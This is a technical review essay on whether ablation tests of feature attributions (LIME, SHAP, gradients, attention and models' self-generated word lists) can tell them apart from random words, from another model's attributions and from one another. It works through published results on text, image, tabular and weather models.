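With 56 configurations, one or two should fall significantly below 50% by chance. A strict correction, which divides the 5% significance level by 56, widens the intervals to about 9.3 points. Three cases then remain significantly below 50%, though the third, at 40.5%, is barely significant.

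Even 50% is slightly too high a standard, because a tie with a random set counts as a loss. A random explanation that tied with 6% of the random sets would have an expected win rate of 47%.

However, an average near 50% can hide failures on individual texts. Gradient attributions for Llama 3.1 had a win rate of 46.0% on short film reviews, which is indistinguishable from chance. But in "gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", they ranked the word "a" highest and lost to every random set. Basu and Chakraborty show three more reviews with a win rate of 0%. For the average to reach 46%, the method must have had high win rates on many other texts.

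On short reviews and news stories, gradient attributions for these models did about as well as random words on average, and a few configurations were probably worse. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that a third are worse than random.

### The replacement rule can reverse the verdict

Comparing an attribution with random words under the same replacement rule is supposed to cancel out the general damage the rule does. *ICE* checks this by repeating the test with a second rule, which fills the gaps with passages from other texts in the dataset after filtering out words that would reveal the label.

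For attention attributions for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the win rate was 86.4% when the unselected words were deleted and 42.6% when they were replaced. For gradient attributions on the same model and dataset, it barely changed, from 83.7% with deletion to 83.4% with replacement. A tester who used deletion would conclude that attention was slightly better than gradients and that both easily beat chance, while one who used replacement would conclude that attention was far worse than gradients and no better than chance.

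This was an extreme case. Over 21 attention configurations on the three datasets with shorter texts, the median gap was 1.7 points, and on Qwen 2.5 with sentence pairs the two rules gave win rates of 77.3% and 77.5%. On full-length reviews, replacement usually gave the *higher* win rate. For Llama 3.2, the win rate was 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves very little for the model to read.

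Basu and Chakraborty also tried two kinds of mask on GPT-2, with 100 short reviews. Attention's win rate fell from 59.8% with deletion to about 13% with masking. They say that masks produce degenerate outputs in models like GPT-2, which continue text and have not learned to read around gaps. That is surely right, but the random sets were masked in the same way and still did far better. A matched random baseline therefore cancels the damage only if the removal method harms every selection of words equally.

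The choice of K can also change which method scores higher. On German texts, GPT-2's gradient attributions scored 54.5% and its attention attributions 47.2% when the tester kept 10% of the tokens. When the tester kept half the tokens, attention scored higher, at 66.6% compared with 42.0% for gradients.

LIME appears only in an appendix, where Basu and Chakraborty tested four methods on BERT with 100 random draws for each text. They report the share of texts on which each method significantly beat random attributions. On short reviews, the share was 11.4% for LIME and 0% for the other three methods. On full-length reviews, it was 57.4% for gradients, 33.2% for attention and 0% for LIME. On the remaining three datasets, it was 0% for every method.

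The 0% rates make the attributions look worse than they may be. With 100 random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 101, or 0.0099. The paper corrects for multiple testing with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at the 10% level. If the correction covers all 500 texts in a dataset, a p-value of 0.0099 is significant only when at least 50 texts reach it. LIME could then have beaten all 100 random sets on 49 texts, about ten times as many as expected by chance, and still have a recorded rate of 0%.

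### When random selections do just as well

Some removal tests on images fail to separate computed attributions from random ones. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten attribution methods with random attributions on three image classifiers and three datasets. The tests removed pixels in steps of 10%, up to the whole image, and replaced them with an average value. On the usual removal scores, the random attributions did about as well as the advanced methods and better than several of them.

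One of their examples suggests why. They ranked the pixels of a bird photograph in three ways, one of them random. Under all three rankings, the classifier's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were removed, and it hardly changed afterwards. On a curve with eleven points, from 0% to 100% of pixels removed, only the points at 10% and 20% can therefore differ much between rankings. If a good attribution produced drops of 0.9 at both points and a random one produced drops of 0.5 and 0.8, their averages over the whole curve would differ by only about 0.05.

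Wu and colleagues suspect that off-distribution inputs cause the sudden collapse. Retraining tests try to avoid this problem by training the model again on the altered data. Stopping the ablation earlier, as Samek and colleagues did in their original experiments, would also help.

### Wide gaps on tabular data

The tests separate computed attributions from random ones most clearly for models that use tabular data. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six types of model to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies would go by air or by truck or ship. The data covered 5,964 shipments and 47 features, such as weight, quantity and destination. They replaced the features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest with their training-data averages, and compared the change in the predicted probability with the change from replacing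 features in random order.

| Five features replaced | Change in probability (points) | Range across models | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP's top five | 18.3 | 14.0–24.4 | 22.5% |
| LIME's top five | 16.3 | 9.2–23.7 | 17.8% |
| Random five | 4.7 | 3.5–7.2 | 5.2% |

LIME's top five features affected every model more than random features affected any model. Balfaqih and Arief trained each type of model 100 times on different splits of the data and tested the explanations on the first 20 versions of each type, 120 models in all.

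The researchers also checked whether the results depended on replacing features with their averages. Forty-three of the features are yes/no indicators, including one for each of 38 destination countries, so an average such as 0.07 is a value no real shipment has. When they instead used values drawn at random from the training data, the changes were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features. SHAP's top five beat each of 20 random orders on all 120 versions. This is good evidence that both methods found features the models relied on, though the researchers seem to have ranked the features once for each model rather than separately for each shipment.

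Random features are easy to beat on this data. In all six models, most of the 47 features have little effect on the output. If only five mattered, a random choice of five would miss all of them 55% of the time. In the ten-word film review, by comparison, 38% of random pairs include "wonderful" or "moving". Many of the random replacements also barely change the input. A shipment to Nigeria has a zero for each of the other 37 countries, and replacing one of those zeros with a small average makes little difference. In text, by contrast, deleting even an unimportant word damages the sentence.

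Computed attributions are harder to separate from random ones when a table's features are correlated. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measures faithfulness with a rank correlation that is about 0 for random attributions. On California house prices, SHAP reached 0.63 and LIME 0.71. On a wine-quality dataset with 11 correlated chemical measurements, they reached only 0.29 and 0.31. Both methods still clearly beat chance on the wines, but correlations this low would leave many features in the wrong order.

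The tests separate computed attributions from random ones most easily when the output depends on a few features out of many and K is small enough for random picks to miss them. It also helps if replacing an unimportant feature leaves the rest of the input looking normal. Random selections are much more likely to match computed attributions on long texts with repeated evidence and on images that become unrecognisable after a few removals.

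### A control stronger than chance

A ranking made without using the model can still beat random features. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in a graph neural network that forecasts weather. The network takes in about 4.8 million numbers, grouped into 166 fields. Each field holds one variable, such as temperature at a given height, at one of two time steps.

The test removes a value by setting it to its training average, which changes an unusually large value a lot and an ordinary one hardly at all. Removing the inputs furthest from average first would therefore probably disturb the forecast more than removing inputs at random. This ranking, called input magnitude, serves as a second control beside random order.

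The main method Lucatelli and colleagues tested, integrated gradients, multiplies each input's distance from its average by a measure of the model's sensitivity to it. Its rankings must therefore overlap somewhat with input magnitude, and they did find some overlap for whole fields. To separate the two, they removed each of the 166 fields on its own and recorded how much the forecast changed. They then compared these changes with each field's share of the attribution and of the input magnitude. Attribution predicted the changes better than magnitude did, both for 50 forecasts picked at random and for the 50 with the largest errors.

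They also never removed the latest value of the predicted variable at the predicted location, because a direct connection in the network copies that value to the output. Removing it would cause a large change, so any ranking that put it first would look faithful, however poor the rest of the ranking was.

The same idea could work for text. A tester might rank words by how rare they are, or take them from a dictionary of positive and negative words.

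### How little a win over chance shows

An attribution that is half wrong can still easily beat random words. Suppose an attribution for the film review picked "wonderful" and "has". Removing both would lower the probability by about 0.16, the same as removing "wonderful" alone. Of the 45 possible pairs, 28 contain neither "wonderful" nor "moving" and would have less effect. The attribution would therefore beat at least 62% of random pairs with only one of its two words right. Over a few hundred reviews, a 62% win rate would be highly statistically significant.

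Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024) provide a real example in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, using a model whose true attributions are known. Their classifier predicts from the abstract whether a biomedical paper will be highly cited. It averages the word vectors and applies a logistic regression, so each word's exact contribution can be calculated from the formula. They ranked words across the whole collection in several ways, removed up to ten top-ranked words from all the abstracts, and measured the area under the curve of predicted probability as it fell.

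| Ranking | Area |
|---|---|
| Exact contributions | 0.50 |
| LIME, averaged over abstracts | 0.48 |
| SHAP | 0.33 |
| Decision tree trained to imitate the classifier | 0.27 |
| LIME, other aggregation | 0.26 |
| Random words | 0 |

Random words scored zero, probably because ten words picked from a large vocabulary don't appear in most abstracts. Every other ranking beat them, but by widely different amounts. One way of combining LIME's explanations scored close to the exact answer, and another scored barely half as high. Both would pass a test that checked only whether a ranking beat random.

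SHAP passed the deletion test on all six freight models, yet any two models shared, on average, only about three of their top five features. Their mean overlap was 0.44, measured as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. Balfaqih and Arief conclude from the deletion test that the models rely on different features. But they compared each model's list only with random features, and one model's top five might also have beaten random features when removed from another model's input.

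## Do the tests separate a model's own attributions from another model's?

Any competent classifier of film reviews will give weight to the word "brilliant", so an attribution computed on one classifier can score well when tested on another.

Limited evidence suggests that a model's own attributions usually do better than another model's, but not by much. In the closest experiment to date, a cheaper model's attributions improved on random choice by about two thirds as much as the model's own did.

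Suppose classifier A was trained on reviews that included star ratings, and classifier B on the same reviews without the ratings. Both classify "8/10. A brilliant film with a slow start" as positive.

| Word removed | Drop in A's probability | Drop in B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| "8/10" (A's top word) | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| "brilliant" (B's top word) | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The test separates the two attributions here, although ablating B's word would still change A's output more than ablating most random words. On a review without a rating, both classifiers would rank "brilliant" first and the attributions would tie.

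The tester needs both columns. With A's alone, B's word might have lost because B is a worse model whose attributions would do badly anywhere. Swapping the lists in both directions removes this possibility:

own-model advantage = ½ × [(A's list on A − B's list on A) + (B's list on B − A's list on B)]

In the example, the advantage is ½ × [(0.35 − 0.10) + (0.30 − 0.00)] = 0.275. If A's list were better than B's by the same amount on both models, the two differences would cancel and the advantage would be zero.

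### Two kinds of other-model explanation

One way for the tester to get an explanation from model B is to ask it to list the important words, but the list may be only a plausible guess.

The other way is to compute an attribution on B, for example with LIME. That attribution measures which words B's output depends on, so a tie may be the correct result.

A search of the research literature found no experiment that put computed, self-generated, other-model and random explanations through the same ablation test, so the comparison has to draw on separate studies. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) compares self-generated explanations with LIME and word omission. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares computed attributions with random ones, but scores them by simulatability, which is how much they improve predictions of the model's answers. The top-ranked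 sentence improved predictions by 16.9 points, and a random sentence by 4.5. Mayne and colleagues swapped written explanations between models, and they too measured simulatability. Most of the ablation evidence comes from attributions computed on another model.

### How far do ablation effects agree across models?

If deleting a sentence had the same effect on every model, no ablation test could separate one model's attributions from another's. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how similar the effects are across eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main dataset has 3,270 passages, each with a true/false question. They deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded

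effect = log-odds of "true" with the sentence − log-odds of "true" without it

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "true" divided by the probability of "false". They then correlated the effects in one model with the effects of the same deletions in another, and squared the result. This r² is the share of the variation in one model's effects that a straight-line formula could predict from the other's.

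| Comparison | r² | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting sentences, median of 55 pairs of models | 0.451 | 0.67 |
| Deleting single words, median of 55 pairs | 0.168 | 0.41 |
| Deleting sentences, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.91 |

The two models in the last row, which are versions of each other, have the highest agreement of any pair. Otherwise, median agreement was only a little higher within families (0.489) than across them (0.439), so a tester can't count on finding a rival that depends on different features by switching to another developer.

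Random variation between runs explains almost none of the disagreement. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five times and calculated that this noise would still allow an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair.

Some of the agreement arises because the deletions included the question and the instructions, and removing the question pushes any model away from its answer, whatever the evidence. For passage sentences alone, the median was 0.404. It fell to 0.017 when the researchers shuffled one model's effects among sentences in comparable positions, so most of the 0.404 reflects the sentences' content rather than their position.

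The single-word correlation matters most because most top-K tests on text delete words. Large effects dominate this kind of correlation, so disagreement over words with little effect can't by itself explain a value as low as 0.168. Word-level ablation results seem to differ enough between models that a test could detect the difference.

### From correlations to top-ranked features

Two models can respond differently to most of a passage and still depend most on the same sentence. A test with K = 1 would then produce a tie, so we can't infer ablation scores from an r² of 0.451.

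Chlenski and colleagues checked how often Qwen 2.5 14B and GPT-4o had the same top sentence. They sorted the passages by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. The two models had the same top sentence in 82% of passages in the top third and 47% of the rest. Qwen's choice would therefore tie with GPT-4o's own on about 59% of all passages.

On the other 41%, GPT-4o's own sentence would win automatically, as word omission does at K = 1. A fair comparison would need attributions from a method that doesn't duplicate the test, such as LIME.

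The researchers also directly measured how much agreement comes from the task. Without using a model, they picked the passage sentence that shared the most content words with the question. In the top third of passages, this was GPT-4o's top sentence 63% of the time, compared with 29% for a sentence picked at random. Word matching therefore closed nearly two thirds of the gap between chance and Qwen's 82%.

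The choice of attribution method can also produce ties. The average attention to each sentence was very similar across the five models whose internals the researchers could inspect, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention predicted almost none of the variation in another's ablation effects (r² of 0.002). Attention rankings from two models will often contain the same sentences, and when they do, no ablation test can separate them.

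### Words from a much simpler classifier

The attributions can also come from a model less similar to the one being tested, such as one that can't read sentences. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) used a logistic regression that sorts news stories into four topics by adding up a weight for each word or two-word phrase. For each story, Patil found the words that most supported the regression's prediction and those that counted most against it. He removed either set, or a random set, from the text and gave the result to the language model DeepSeek-R1.

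DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 0.8475 with the supporting words removed and 0.8537 with random words removed. Of about 7,458 stories, it answered 276 correctly only when random words were removed and 230 correctly only when the supporting words were removed, a net difference of 46. McNemar's test gives (276 − 230)² ÷ (276 + 230) = 4.18, just above the 3.84 needed for significance.

Even this small difference is hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the unaltered stories was 84.7%, so removing the supporting words did not visibly lower it. The difference arose because accuracy was slightly higher after the random removals.

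Removing the words that counted against the regression's prediction had a clearer effect. Accuracy rose to 0.8768, and compared with random removal, it corrected 270 errors and introduced 98. The same test statistic is about 80. Words chosen by a very simple model can therefore influence a large language model in the expected direction, as they should if both models have learned the same associations between words and topics.

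Patil's experiment wasn't designed to compare attributions, and accuracy is the wrong measure for that comparison because a prediction that changes from right to wrong cancels out one that changes from wrong to right. About 7.3% of predictions differed between the supporting and random removals, but accuracy differed by only 0.6 points.

Second, Patil didn't compute any attributions on DeepSeek-R1 itself. The regression may have picked the wrong words for this model, or perhaps no small set of words would have made much difference, since news stories tend to mention their topic repeatedly. Patil also cautions that agreement with the regression's words measures alignment with outside evidence about the task, not faithfulness to the language model's reasoning.

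### Can a cheaper model's attributions stand in?

If a cheap model's attributions were as good as an expensive model's own, using them would save money. LIME typically queries a model about 1,000 times for each explanation, and 50 explanations of GPT-4o's outputs would cost over $100. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes computing the attributions on a small, cheap model instead. It reports that these attributions achieve over 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own, at about 11% of the cost.

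Fidelity here is how often LIME's linear model gives the same answer as the target model on altered inputs. For a proxy attribution, LIME fits the linear model to the cheap model's answers, and the researchers compare its answers with the expensive model's.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only inputs on which both models give the same answer. The researchers also exclude any low-compute model that seems to fall short of 90% on the task, so the screening nearly guarantees the figure.

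Nor is the figure measured from chance. Suppose that GPT-4o gives the same answer on 80% of the altered inputs, and its own LIME explanation predicts 88% of its answers correctly. An explanation that always predicted "no change" would be right 80% of the time, which is already 91% of 88%. (These numbers are made up.)

Two further experiments are closer to an ablation test and include a random arm. The features were worked examples placed in a prompt to show the model what to do. In the first, the researchers removed the lowest-ranked examples for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. A better ranking should let them remove more. In the second, they added poisoned examples until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative attribution.

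| Result | Random choice | Cheap model's attributions | GPT-4o's own attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples removed, average of eight tasks | 45.9% | 55.4% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy after clean-up, film reviews | 87.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Accuracy after clean-up, likely continuations | 88.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy after clean-up, everyday physics | 79.6% | 90.7% | 91.5% |

On all eight tasks in the first experiment, GPT-4o's own attributions beat the cheap proxy model's, which in turn beat random choice. Liu and colleagues say that the proxy reached 91.7% of the performance of GPT-4o's own attributions. The proxy captured (55.4 − 45.9) ÷ (60.5 − 45.9), or about 65%, of their improvement over random choice. That share ranges from 51% to 86% across the tasks.

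The second experiment hardly separates a model's own attributions from a proxy's. They differ by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 points, while both beat random removal by 5 to 12 points. A likely reason is that a misleading example misleads both models, so either model's attributions can identify it. This is the same problem as with "brilliant", but for whole examples instead of words.

The consistent gap in the first experiment is the best evidence that an ablation test can separate a model's own attributions from another model's. If the order on each task were random, the chance of getting this order on all eight tasks would be 1 in 256. That figure assumes the tasks are independent, but five of them come from the same benchmark and may not be.

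But the researchers didn't test GPT-4o's attributions on the Qwen 2.5 models, which were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The Qwen attributions may have done worse on GPT-4o because weaker models are worse at recognising useful examples, not because they came from a different model. If GPT-4o's attributions had also beaten Qwen's own on Qwen, the gap would have had little to do with which model produced the attributions.

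### Models trained to predict ablation results

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did make the swap. They asked whether a model could learn to predict the results of ablations on itself better than another model could. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. They took multiple-choice questions with four options and added a hint naming one option at random.
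2. They ran the target model with and without the hint and recorded both answers.
3. They trained a second copy of the target to predict, from the question and hint, whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the answer would be without it.
4. They trained a different model on the same results and compared the two on new questions.

There were 12,642 training examples and 1,395 test questions for each target. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

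| Target model | Trained copy of the target | Other model, trained | Target, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

(Qwen and Llama serve as each other's "other model".)

Each target's own copy predicted it better than the other explainer did, by 25.3 points for Qwen and 7.1 for Llama. The average, 16.2 points, is the own-model advantage from the formula above. This advantage can't come from one explainer being better in general, because each explainer did better than the other on its own target.

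The difference between 25.3 and 7.1 probably shouldn't be read as a difference in self-knowledge, because Li and colleagues gave the targets different hints to get a reasonable mix of changed and unchanged answers. Qwen's hints took the form "The answer is B", while Llama's were about the answer to "the previous, unrelated question". Both explainers saw the same hints for each target, so the comparison within each row is fair.

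Qwen's results without training are a reason to be cautious about self-generated explanations. It predicted that its answer would change only 8.6% of the time, but the answer changed on 67% of the test questions.

Li and colleagues attribute a model's advantage in predicting itself to privileged access, meaning that a model can draw on information about its own workings that other models lack. But the advantage may have a simpler explanation. To predict correctly, the explainer has to name the answer that the target would give without the hint. A copy of Qwen can do this by answering the question itself, while Llama will be wrong wherever its answer would differ from Qwen's. The copy could also tell whether the hint changes the answer by comparing its own answers with and without the hint. Neither step requires insight into how the hint influenced the answer.

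When the researchers scored only the prediction of whether the answer would change, the advantage remained large for Qwen (87.0 against 70.5) but was small for Llama (74.2 against 71.3). These are F1 scores, which penalize both missed changes and false alarms, and they weight the changed and unchanged cases equally.

Which account is right matters little for ablation tests. Under both, removing the same hint affects two models of similar size differently enough that swapping their explanations would noticeably change the scores. However, the experiment isn't a top-K ablation test, since the researchers chose what to remove and the explainers predicted the outcome instead of ranking features. The "other model" was also a stronger comparison than usual, because it had learned from thousands of ablations of the target.

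### Which inputs could reveal a difference?

Qwen and GPT-4o have the same top sentence on 59% of passages, and all of these would end in ties. The tester therefore needs about 2.4 times as many passages as they would if the top sentences always differed. The average gap will also look small, even if the test works well on the other passages.

Selecting the passages where the models differ helps, but ablation often has little effect on those passages. Chlenski and colleagues found the most agreement where one sentence strongly supported the answer, which was usually "true" in those cases. The models agreed less when the answer was "false". Often it was false because the passage didn't mention something, and no single sentence provides that evidence. Deleting any one sentence may therefore have little effect, and both models' attributions could get low scores.

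The models also agree less when only one of them is wrong. Among passages where Qwen's answer rested strongly on one sentence, Qwen and each of the six commercially hosted models in the study had the same top sentence 66–80% of the time when both gave the same wrong answer, but only 40–49% of the time when the hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right. This isn't a fair comparison, because the models gave different answers in the second case.

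The tester therefore needs inputs on which both models give the same answer for different, removable reasons. The "8/10" review is one such input. The tester could create as many more as needed by training two copies of a classifier, one with a telltale marker in its positive reviews and one without, as with the newsgroup headers. The tester should then add the marker only to reviews that both copies already classify as positive, and should choose those reviews before seeing any ablation scores. Otherwise, the selection could favour whichever attribution most resembles the test.

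The hint experiment suggests a way to find such inputs without training anything. Suppose the correct answer to a question is B and the hint also names B. Without the hint, one model would still choose B, while the other would choose C. With the hint, both answer B, but only the second model depends on it. An attribution computed on the second model should therefore rank the hint first, and one computed on the first model should rank it low. If an ablation test on the second model didn't separate these two attributions, the failure couldn't be explained by both models relying on the same words.

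## Do self-generated explanations score as well as computed ones?

A language model can list important words in the same reply as its answer, with almost no extra computation, whereas LIME needs hundreds or thousands of extra queries.

In the first experiments, self-generated and computed explanations scored about equally. In most later experiments, the computed ones scored higher. But the computed methods with the clearest leads alter the input and record how the output changes, much as the test does, which gives them an advantage.

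### ChatGPT on film reviews

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT classified each sentence as positive or negative and scored every word from −1 to 1. One prompt put the scores before the answer, and another put them after it. The researchers compared these scores with those from word omission and LIME, which used an average of 183 queries per sentence. They couldn't obtain ChatGPT's probabilities, so they had it state its confidence from 0 to 1 and used that instead.

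The explanations were tested by deleting words. Higher is better for comprehensiveness and label flips, and lower is better for the other two scores.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Top word flips label | Fraction of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scores before answer* | | | | |
| Word omission | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 0.55 |
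| *Answer before scores* | | | | |
| Word omission | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 0.56 |

No method scores best throughout. Removing ChatGPT's top word flipped three more labels than removing LIME's under one prompt and three fewer under the other, and a difference of three sentences in 100 could easily arise by chance.

ChatGPT and LIME are less evenly matched at a fixed K. The researchers also had ChatGPT name only its most important words, about one in five. In this version, LIME scored 0.17 and 0.18 on comprehensiveness under the two prompts, while ChatGPT's lists scored 0.10 and 0.11. On sufficiency, however, ChatGPT's lists were ahead by 0.01 under both prompts.

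The explanations that scored alike disagreed strongly about which words mattered. The researchers suggest that the test may lack the power to separate good explanations from bad ones, or that all three methods may be mediocre and a much better explanation may exist that none of them found.

Their data support the first reason. ChatGPT tended to give round numbers such as 0.5 and 0.8, and its stated confidence often didn't change when a word was removed. With the scores-first prompt, word omission gave 82.6% of words a score of exactly zero. ChatGPT's own scores were coarse too, averaging 2.7 different values in a sentence of about 18 words. The researchers broke ties at random, so beyond the first few words they were often comparing one random order with another.

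Redundant evidence can also produce a tie. If a review calls a film "superb" and "gripping" and each list includes only one of those words, deleting that word leaves the other in place, so both lists can score near zero.

A tester could check for this by deleting both lists together. If this changes the output far more than deleting either list alone, and more than deleting the same number of random words, the lists probably contain separate pieces of real evidence. The ChatGPT experiment included neither joint deletions nor random-word deletions, so its results can't show whether both explanations were good or both were bad.

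### Classifying without the words that mattered

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested explanations without using confidence scores. They asked a model to list the words without which it could not determine the answer. The model could list any number of words. They then replaced those words with a "redacted" marker and asked the model to classify the text again in a new conversation, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The explanation passed if the model no longer gave its original answer. The researchers kept only the texts that each model had classified correctly.

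The researchers tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on film reviews, two sets of questions about short stories, and sentence pairs. The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. Llama 2 70B's word lists did well on sentence pairs and the simpler story questions, but not on film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than any other model. When the models blanked out words themselves instead of listing them, Falcon 40B was well ahead on the reviews and on one set of story questions. Rewording the prompts made little difference to Llama 2 70B, the model they tried this on.

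One example from the paper shows how strict the check is. Llama 2 called a review of a film about Ned Kelly negative and listed "awful" and "worst" as the important words. It still answered "negative" with both words redacted, though the rest of the review complained that an Australian story seemed to be set in America and that its hero had an Irish accent.

This explanation failed because the prompt had asked for the words without which the sentiment could not be determined. But "awful" and "worst" may still have been the two most influential words in the review, and LIME's top two could easily have failed as well. Madsen and colleagues did not compare the lists with computed attributions or random words, so their pass rates show how often a list was complete enough to stop the model from answering, but not whether it was better than LIME's.

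### Models that ignore the text

A model can also keep its answer because it wasn't using the text. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, on a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible answers (follows, contradicts or neither). They masked the words identified in each explanation and counted how often the predicted label changed.

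For Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, no explanation flipped more than 4% of the labels. Masking every word of both sentences flipped only 2.3% for Mistral and 0.3% for Llama 2. These models gave nearly the same answer regardless of the sentences, and their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Masking the instructions as well raised the flip rate to as much as 100%. On such a model, a tie between LIME and a self-generated explanation wouldn't show that the two are equally good, because the answer barely depends on the words being ranked. Masking all the ranked words before comparing explanations is an easy way to check for this.

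The researchers then trained the models on the task and repeated the test on 300 sentence pairs. Each method could mask no more words in a pair than people had marked as evidence. Saliency, the computed attribution in the table, scores each word by how sensitive the output is to small changes in that word's vector.

| Words masked | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.7% | 45.0% | 36.7% |
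| Self-generated (short prompt) | 40.3% | 55.0% | 50.7% |
| Saliency | 52.7% | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| Marked by people | 49.7% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| All words | 66.3% | 63.0% | 77.3% |

Training made the test informative. The self-generated explanations beat random words on all three models. Saliency clearly beat the self-generated explanations on Mistral, by 12 points, but on the two Llama models the scores were too close to tell which was better with 300 pairs. On a second dataset, about 100 biographies of medical workers in which the model had to identify the person's occupation, both methods beat random words, and their scores were again too close to tell which was better.

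Scores depend heavily on how many words an explanation can name. On the sentence pairs, GPT-3.5's explanations flipped 77% of labels with no length limit, but 41% when limited to a fifth of the words, the same as random words. Comparing the unlimited lists with a short LIME list would have suggested that GPT-3.5 explained itself very well.

### People who have never seen the model

Human annotators marked important words without access to the model. After training, ablating those words still flipped more labels than ablating the words in the self-generated explanations, for all three models on both datasets. In four of the six cases, it also flipped more labels than the best of the three computed attributions that Fayyaz and colleagues tried.

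One sentence pair suggests why. The first sentence describes five children playing soccer, and the second describes ten children playing. People marked "five" and "ten", the words that create the contradiction, while Llama 3 named "children" and "playing".

A well-trained model should rely on much the same evidence as people do, so the high scores for human markings don't make the test invalid. But they show that a plausible guess about the task can score well without any information about the model. According to *Mind the Gap*, the word lists that models give are this kind of "guess", based on their training data.

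In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) also included human markings, and found that they scored about the same as the self-generated and computed explanations. They tested four language models on film-review sentences in English, Danish and Italian and on news articles that might contain signs of forced labour. Their computed method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output backwards through the network and divides the credit among the input tokens. They masked the chosen tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell.

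Without a limit, the models named about 80% of the words in the film reviews, while people had marked about 30%. The researchers therefore asked the models to name no more words than people had marked, but the models sometimes exceeded that limit. The researchers set no limit for the models on the news articles, although the computed attributions and a random baseline still used the same number of tokens as people had marked.

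Human markings, self-generated explanations and computed attributions had comparable effects on the probability, and which scored best depended on the model and the task. But they contained different words. On the English reviews, the explanations from three of the four models agreed moderately well with the human markings, with Cohen's kappa between 0.53 and 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The computed attributions did not agree much better than chance with either the human markings or the models' explanations.

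Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations are good explanations for text classification because they match human judgement better than computed attributions do and are about as faithful. The similar faithfulness is weak evidence for this, because the computed attributions usually gave the most credit to the task instructions, such as the question or the definition of a class, rather than to the text being classified. The researchers found this when they investigated why removing the tokens those attributions ranked highest had so little effect.

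### Summaries and single words

The gaps are wider when the computed method alters the input. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a toolkit that adapts LIME and similar methods to long texts and written outputs. To compare it with self-explanations, the researchers had a language model summarise news articles from the XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail collections. They numbered the sentences and phrases of each article and asked the model to rank them by importance to the summary. They then deleted the top-ranked pieces, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed.

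They measured the change in two ways. First, they measured how far the probability the model gave to its original summary fell. Second, they had another language model judge how the new summary compared with the original. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better, with the range for three computed methods.

| Articles | Model | Measure | Computed | Self-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
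| XSUM | Granite 3.3 8B | Probability | 18.9–19.0 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite 3.3 8B | Text comparison | 14.2–15.4 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | Text comparison | 12.3–12.7 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite 3.3 8B | Probability | 16.9–17.4 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite 3.3 8B | Text comparison | 11.0–11.9 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | Text comparison | 13.5–14.1 | 13.5 |

MExGen was more faithful in all cases but one, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues say it was more faithful in all of them. The exception is in the last row, where the simplest of the three methods, which deletes one piece of text at a time, tied with DeepSeek's own ranking.

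The comparison favours the computed methods. They ranked pieces by deleting text and recording the same measure the researchers later used to grade them. Granite had no access to that measure when it ranked the pieces. In an earlier experiment against another computed method, the researchers computed attributions with one measure and graded them with another, and MExGen still scored higher. They didn't repeat this in the comparison with self-explanations, where it would have been most useful.

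In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025), the method for computing explanations is almost the same as the test used to score them. Two versions of the model Tulu 2 classified the sentiment of short texts and named the most important word in each. To compute an explanation, the researchers redacted each word in turn and chose the one whose removal lowered the probability of the answer most. To test it, they redacted the chosen word and checked whether the answer changed.

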